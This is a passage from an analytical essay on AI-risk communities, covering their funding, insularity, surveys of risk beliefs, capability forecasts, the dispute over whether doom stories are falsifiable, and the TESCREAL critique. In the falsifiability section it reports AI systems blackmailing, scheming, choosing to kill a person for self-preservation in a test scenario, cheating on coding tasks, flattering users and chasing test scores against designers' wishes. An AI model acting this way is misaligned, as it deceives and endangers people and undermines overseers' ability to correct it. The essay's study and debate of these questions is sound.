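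Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder of work on AI risk. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to support researchers, fellowships, conferences and new organisations. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI still divides the community. Critics say the grant helped start a race towards dangerous systems. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Neither side can test what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental donors can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, whereas donors who want to prevent extinction must rely on indirect signs of success. Which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about AI, so a foundation with a mistaken view could fund work based on it for years without discovering the mistake.

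According to Campos and Schiff, influence moved around 2015 and 2016 from Yudkowsky's institute to effective altruists who expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem was more tractable. Many of them wanted to work with AI companies. This fits the suspicion that funders favoured people who wanted AI built safely over people who did not want it built, but Open Philanthropy supported Yudkowsky's institute too. The less pessimistic group also had research projects that donors could fund immediately.

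Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund expanded the field quickly in 2022. Some of its grants freed computer science professors from a term's teaching to do research. Ahmed says some recipients treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what cause it served. In November the FTX exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community disappeared within a year, but by 2024 she found it bigger than ever. Open Philanthropy was still making grants, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT within weeks of the bankruptcy, which gave millions of people a reason to think about AI.

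### How large is the field?

Between January 2024 and late 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy put more than $205 million into groups working on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That is about $100 million a year, compared with an average of under $50 million a year between 2016 and 2023, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of grant. The field has other income too. AI companies pay their own safety staff, and *Math for AI safety* lists the British government's AI Security Institute and two smaller grant-makers among the other funders. These sums are still modest for the AI industry, where training one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone.

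Any count of people depends heavily on who qualifies. In their collection of conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose work matched only safety keywords, of whom 1,233 had written at least two of the papers. Both numbers include researchers outside the AI-risk communities and leave out campaigners, grant-makers and people who publish only on forums. They give a rough idea of the size of a research field but are a poor estimate of how many people share its fears.

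### Closed on one side, open on the other

The same study is the best evidence on how separate safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, but its best-known figure, that 83% of collaborations stayed within one type, probably overstates the gap. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics specialists had 68.2%. These rates combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record, about half the network. Also, because the labels are based on keywords, co-authors tend to get the same label automatically.

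Some of the separation is still real. If the specialists had chosen partners from both fields at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of authors from different fields were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

Their warning that a few people hold the two fields together has weaker support. The best-connected 5% of authors (the abstract says papers) lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86.4% after random shuffling, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the network's general dependence on prolific authors rather than from the quarrel between the fields.

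The border with industry is much more open. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* maps collaborations in AI safety and shows individual researchers with mixed credentials connecting universities to AI companies. It also covers job advertisements, in which employers have to describe the ideal candidate for work that nobody has fully defined. The paper concludes that AI safety is a "space between fields", a trading zone in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people, money and prestige without having to agree on what the work is for.

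On this reading, the field's ambiguities are useful to it and need not be signs of immaturity or deceit. A company can treat a safety test as product quality, and a non-profit can treat the same test as preparation for superintelligence. Some apparent contradictions in the field's publications could also have an innocent explanation, since its members write for employers with different aims. But an arrangement can benefit everyone who takes part and still harm people outside it. For example, safety researchers who can move easily between a company and the bodies that evaluate it may hesitate to offend a future employer.

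Transformer's account of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how many of these ties one organisation can have. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

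### What insularity protected and what it cost

The field might not have survived without its own institutions. Private donors and a friendly forum gave its ideas time to develop when most academics were suspicious of them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies also had little interest in funding the work. A researcher who depended on ordinary reviewers in 2005 would have had to choose another subject, whether or not the worry about AI was sound.

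That is a strong defence of the early years, but it is weaker now. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no shortage of students for it. The remaining argument is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Both are probably right about the time saved, but a field also relies on outside review and unfamiliar colleagues to find mistakes that its members all share.

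Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One of the three reasons he heard was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The harm from this attitude is clearest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety field ignore mainstream venues and then "rediscover" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the subject's popularity on the tastes of grant-makers and of the leaders of the AI company Anthropic.

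Critics of research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, compare it to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. They say most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that AGI was near. These critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it. Their argument doesn't show that any particular result is wrong, but it is a good reason for people with no stake in the answer to repeat the experiments.

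Insular groups may also understate danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its drawbacks. A closed company may therefore hide alarming results, while a closed community of worried people may overrate them. A reader who sees only published papers cannot tell which effect is larger.

The charge of groupthink also needs qualifying. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, held in 2023 and early 2024, and found them more divided than outsiders might suppose. The interviewer had asked them to give their own views and avoid deferring to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than they would show when choosing a project or a grant. Members also argue fiercely about whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. But people can disagree about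 all of this while sharing the premise that advanced AI may well be catastrophic, and a panel drawn from the field is unlikely to include anyone who rejects that premise.

### Proposals for stricter norms

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share benchmarks, conference tracks and methods. One proposed benchmark would test both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly. A simpler reform would be for researchers to declare who funds them, as those in other fields routinely do. Ahmed complains that she has seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Declarations would help readers decide which studies to check more closely, although they would not correct a biased study.

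*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers the most detailed plan. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter standards than ordinary AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. Most engineers would be impressed by a system that behaves well 99.9% of the time, but it could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 0.1%. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with graded levels of disclosure for findings too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

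In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. This suggests that the field is better at admitting doubts about its work than at letting outsiders investigate them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also did all the coding alone and did not apply the same test to ordinary AI papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse than other AI research.

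Navaie recognises that whoever adopts the code first will publish more slowly than rivals, and so designed its scoring system for conferences, funders and laboratories to use. Coefficient Giving could probably do more than any conference, because it funds so much of the field and could make outside verification a condition of its grants. It would need to find verifiers who do not depend on its money.

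## What do members expect of AI, and how have their forecasts fared?

Members of AI-risk communities forecast both AI's capabilities, such as the year in which it will do research better than people, and catastrophes, such as the chance that AI will kill everyone this century. Capability forecasts have a record of hits and misses going back to the 1960s, but catastrophe forecasts have almost no record, because no such catastrophe has happened and most of the forecast periods have not ended.

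### The premise that optimists and pessimists share

Fisher and Severini argue that the question of whether AI will transform society at all comes before the dispute over whether it will help or harm. They divide both transformationalists, who expect such a change, and sceptics by how certain they claim to be. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge, Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, treat the transformation as inevitable, while weak ones treat it as likely. Bostrom, for example, makes it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Modis, who uses S-curves, is a weak sceptic. Strong sceptics, such as Boden, reject long-range forecasts altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the firmest, declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

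"Strong" and "weak" describe confidence, so they don't separate hopeful people from fearful ones. Someone who gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving this century but thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone is a weak transformationalist with a P(doom) of nearly 50%.

Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have more to prove than sceptics, because anyone who says AGI is coming must argue that a machine can be intelligent, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The last requirement is probably too strict. AGI could arrive even while progress was slowing, if little enough remained to be done. The singularity, however, does require progress to speed up.

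Some of the evidence for early AGI also comes from people who already took the idea seriously. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and that the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. Researchers who thought AGI was silly had little reason to attend or reply.

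### Surveys of belief

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the reasons for experts' views. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

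Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters. In the first, people who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that operators could always switch off a misbehaving system. They generally wanted AGI sooner. In the second, people who believed advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself also tended to believe that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

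Many respondents held views from more than one cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is reasonable, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

The safety researchers in this sample were the group most worried about AI, and they also expected the most from it. They gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They were also more inclined to believe that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57 against 2.40 for academics. But they made up only about 9% of respondents, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them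 answered these questions.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit this figure.) The least concerned people knew the least about such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should explain them better. This might help, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that learning these ideas would make people more concerned.

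Wider surveys give some idea of how unusual the communities' expectations were. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites a survey of 1,714 AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2047, while users of two public forecasting sites expected it in 2031 or 2032. The definitions differed, so the gap may not be exactly 15 years, but the sites' users clearly expected human-level AI sooner than the researchers did.

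The 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about what form human-level AI would take and what dangers it would pose. Seven thought the first such system would resemble an improved version of 2023's language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. The interviewer chose people for variety, seniority and ease of contact. He invited several people from Yudkowsky's institute, but none were available, so the sample lacks the most pessimistic part of the field.

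LessWrong's reader surveys are useful mainly for showing that fear of AI did not always dominate the site. In 2012, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100. Anyone who read the site could answer, and regular readers were probably more likely to respond than people who had left. We can't estimate the average P(doom) in AI-risk communities from any of these samples, because nobody has a list of members to sample from.

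### Why informed people disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to bring the two sides together. The institute selected 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, made up of specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

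The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change their minds. Answers to the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the disagreement did not come only from different expectations about the near future. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of such effects and the concerned group 40%.

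Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The premises were current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes or value judgements. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find premises that could not both be true.

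The conclusions about existential risk were pessimistic in 106 cases, optimistic in 87 and neutral in 16. The two sides seldom disagreed about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is slight, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agree that extinction is unacceptable and on what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that a permanent guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

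In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, guests often accepted the same evidence that a chatbot reduced loneliness but disagreed about whether this counted as real connection. If Koçak and colleagues are right, new evidence should be more useful in the dispute about extinction than in the one about companionship.

But they may have underestimated the role of values. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, and the models had to infer them. Fridman also chose guests he found interesting, and most of them are used to arguing in public. Someone who fears AI because a respected friend does would not appear in this collection.

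### The early dates

The first predicted dates were too early. The ultraintelligent machine Good predicted did not exist by 2000. Around 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010, but it never built such an AI. Vinge's range, which ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 both still have a few years left.

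Vague forecasts are harder to score. The Extropians' 2002 poll, for example, pointed to a world-changing breakthrough in 2017. Most respondents probably had something like molecular nanotechnology or superintelligence in mind, and neither arrived. But a generous judge could call the forecast exactly right, because in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

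*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examines a wider record of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. People would produce this pattern if they chose dates near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them soon. A prediction that AI is 20 years away could still come true, even after decades of such predictions being wrong.

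Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that use in the United States has reached about 92% and is still growing. Modis had warned that his figure was not strictly scientific, but his error shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling from the middle of an S-curve, where small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot.

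### From dates to measurements

Unlike Good and Vinge, recent forecasters can measure how far AI has come. Their best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

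In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

These figures can be used to score at least one member's forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her prediction much too conservative. The November result is close to her original figure, though the comparison is not exact because METR had changed the tasks by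 then. The error margins are also wide, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate.

Critics doubt that the graph can support forecasts of AGI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the original tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them, mistakes have minor consequences, and they require no cooperation. He also thinks that METR tested too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that software is only one kind of work.

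METR partly answers these objections in its update by including more open-ended tasks, but the models did worse on those tasks, which partly supports the objections. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

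This pattern matches a forecast Richard Ngo made in *Big Picture AI Safety* more than two years earlier. He expected AI to be extremely good at short tasks long before it could work alone for a month, and guessed that it would publish theoretical physics papers first. The forecast did not depend on a date, and it was a good one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes current models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, while the METR tests suggest that they still lack judgement.

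AI agents do less well on OpenAI's own research than on METR's tasks. *Research acceleration* estimates from OpenAI's records that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, would therefore be under four hours on this work, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code.

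In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks are skewed toward tidy problems and that forecasts based on them are misleading. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He is probably right about the level of performance, but it is still improving quickly, with success on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13% to 35% in seven months.

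### The forecasts of November 2026

Members' expectations changed most dramatically after a study of a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. No figure from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the four researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

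Five days later the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median date for such a system had been around 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

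The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. After *AI 2027*, its members came to expect slower progress. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for a fully automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change. They also admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an automated programmer, or whether any finite one would.

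Their August model did badly on the question that mattered most in November. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. One miss of that size could be bad luck, but it is a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues then updated the same model with the new result and also tried several simpler extrapolations. Most of these point to 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on figures from Anthropic, which may not be typical. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

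Other members were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, prominent members underestimated AI that year, which counts against the idea that they always expect too much. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year.

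### Which forecasts can anyone score?

| Forecast | Made | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine probably exists before 2000 | 1965 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: smarter-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Still open |
| Singularity Institute: its own AI surpasses humans by 2020 | About 2001 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil: singularity in the mid-2040s | 2005 | Still open |
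| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Close, on a changed set of tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | November 2026 | Can be scored in about a year |
| Concerned forecasters: 20% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2023 | Cannot be scored yet |

Catastrophe forecasts are hard to score even when they have a date. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his forecast as an outlier even among people who fear AI. If neither happens by May 2027, that will count against him only a little, because "reasonable chance" might mean 10%.

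Forecasters usually score many predictions together. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, a forecast of 20% will score 0.04 and a forecast of 0.12% will score almost zero. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to calculate the scores, so any comparison that is made will favour the sceptics, whether or not their estimates were sensible.

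Some forecasts also use terms that people understand differently. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Someone could reasonably claim that the forecast had already come true in the second sense.

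### Are the stories of doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the best-known catastrophe forecast is unscientific. They run Mechanize, which aims in the long term to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy, so they have a great deal to lose if the public accepts the forecast. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who argue that current training methods give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that a system powerful enough to act on them would kill everyone as a side effect.

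In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list AI behaviour that they think their theory predicts. In their examples, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok produced antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update, and chatbots have drawn some users into delusion and suicide.

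Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and some, like Hitler, do far worse. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. They also argue that models have become much easier to control since the first version of GPT, because OpenAI released each one, noticed its faults and corrected them.

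The "human drives" explanation has the same weakness as the theory it is meant to replace. People have done so many terrible things that it would fit almost any harmful act by an AI, including an attempt to seize power. Human motives would also not be reassuring in a system far more capable than any dictator. One commenter on the essay conceded that the book's evidence was fairly weak but still thought it meaningful.

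The argument about friendly behaviour is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because companies repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since people know a lot about their colleagues' motives from being human themselves, and nobody has trained the colleague to look generous. But it raises a good question about whether any behaviour could count against the theory.

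In his essays on reasoning, Yudkowsky taught a rule from probability theory. If seeing something would make a theory more likely, then looking for it and not seeing it must make the theory less likely. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the theory that AI has alien drives, and expects a certain test to reveal blackmail 80% of the time if the theory is true and 40% if it is false. Blackmail should raise their estimate to 67%, and its absence should lower it to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat ordinary polite conversation as weak evidence, because it is expected whether or not AI has alien drives, but they can't treat blackmail in a test as strong support and then ignore all the tests in which a model had a similar opportunity and behaved well.

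The thesis as a whole would be false if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for it. But nobody can safely run that test, just as nobody can safely test the claim that a full-scale nuclear war would end civilisation. Barnett and colleagues accept that they cannot demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask for predictions about weaker systems, and they say that Yudkowsky did not foresee how well language models would work or how easily companies would make them behave. In their view, he has always explained such developments afterwards.

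The two sides also disagree about what training does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for having children but left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only genes, which contain little of what a brain learns. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they think it is more like a child's upbringing, which usually produces the values a culture teaches. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't prove that AI will be safe. Children have human instincts that an AI lacks, and training can reward the wrong behavior, so a model that cheats on a coding test may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

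New incidents have not settled the matter. Mother Jones reports that leading models tended to put high test scores above their designers' wishes, most prominently in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as another case of an AI pursuing something its makers did not want. Barnett and colleagues had already listed this kind of cheating among the plausible risks, and could say that engineers will correct it as they corrected earlier faults.

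Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued about financial motives. One found it hard to trust people whose business is to speed up AI. Another replied that Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year and depends on donors who are afraid of AI. These motives are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that an argument is wrong.

The most important disagreement is about whether there will be time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must get alignment right on the first try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI is hard to control but unable to take over. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. Engineers could find and correct faults during this period if it lasts long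 enough and weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Capability forecasts therefore affect the forecast of catastrophe, because faster progress would shorten the period. If AI progress doubled in speed everywhere, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a four-year period would last two years.

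## Can one consistently expect both utopia and extinction?

Many critics treat hopes of an AI utopia and fears of extinction from AI as parts of one ideology. It is best known as TESCREAL, an acronym that the philosopher Émile Torres coined while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists, who follow the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, expect people to merge with technology and spread through the universe.

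### The charge

Torres explained the idea to a wide audience in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. In this account, believers at first expected AGI to bring abundance, immortality and a civilisation of trillions of people among the stars. As AGI seemed to get closer, some began to worry that it would destroy humanity, and the utopia with it. Torres therefore places the hopeful and the fearful in one movement, which expects AGI to be either a "God" or a "demon".

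Gebru and Torres published their paper on the TESCREAL bundle in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of why anyone is trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about funding, and histories of eugenics, to which they trace the whole bundle. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they see the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". They point out that prominent people who warn of doom also say the benefits are worth the risk. They also object to the goal of building AGI, because nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is meant to do everything.

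The science journalist Adam Becker independently reached a similar conclusion in *More Everything Forever* (2025), where he argues that the hope and the fear rest on the same inflated view of AI. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" in which people need only align the AI and avert the apocalypse, and technology will take care of everything else. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that the book opens with Yudkowsky, who hopes for perfect health, immortality and something better than a mansion with robot servants for everyone. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say more bluntly, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." According to Religion News Service, they accept that some people who sign warnings about AI are sincere, but suspect others of advertising how powerful their products are.

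These critics accuse people of being wrong, self-interested or dangerous, but these accusations don't show that anyone's beliefs contradict each other. If the hope for utopia and the fear of extinction form one ideology, they probably fit together rather well.

Some of the criticism is about how predicting both utopia and extinction affects the public. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of salvation and apocalypse together make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for a related effect in 69,290 conference papers and found that only eight of the 2,182 papers on AI safety mentioned race. The number is low partly because a language model had to give each paper a single label, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually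 count as ethics. The figures also can't show that dreams of utopia caused the neglect. Even if they did, that wouldn't make the two predictions inconsistent, since true statements can distract the public as easily as contradictory ones.

### How much do the two camps share?

In a later defence of the acronym, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Gil Verdon "identical twins" apart from one disagreement about superintelligence. Both want it eventually, and both want our posthuman successors to colonise the universe. But Verdon would build it now and doesn't mind whether it shares human values, while Yudkowsky would wait until someone knows how to make it share them.

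That exception is very large, because Yudkowsky thinks that following Verdon's advice would kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind. Wanting the same kind of future doesn't mean that the two nearly agree.

Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, compares Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen more carefully. Brennan agrees that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligent life should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice that both sides believe in elections and free speech. Brennan thinks the acronym TESCREAL is useful for pointing out such background assumptions to outsiders.

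Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of each person in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI without wanting to become posthuman. Members joke about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they follow a chain of strange arguments only so far, and different members stop at different points. One person may accept AI risk but reject the idea that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Brennan admits that members often can't explain why they stopped where they did. This is a weakness, but someone who rejects a conclusion without being able to say which premise is false may still have consistent beliefs.

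Torres replies that the bundle was never meant to be uniform, and attributes the objection to the "narcissism of small differences". But Torres has changed the test for membership. The Truthdig article counted anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, while the later essay requires a person to believe that we ought to create a posthuman species. A rationalist who gives to malaria charities as an effective altruist and has no wish to create posthumans would meet the first test but not the second. The newer test is better because it picks out an actual belief, but it excludes people who fear extinction because they want their children to live.

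*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) offers a way to keep what is sound in the criticism by separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. Similarly, people who all value justice disagree about what it requires. Critics of TESCREAL attack a conception in which AGI has a grand and desirable place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still want to know whether a powerful AI would be safe.

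Nobody has good figures on how common the full set of beliefs is. Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader of the essay guessed 5–10% of adults there, and neither cited a survey.

### The arithmetic of hope and fear

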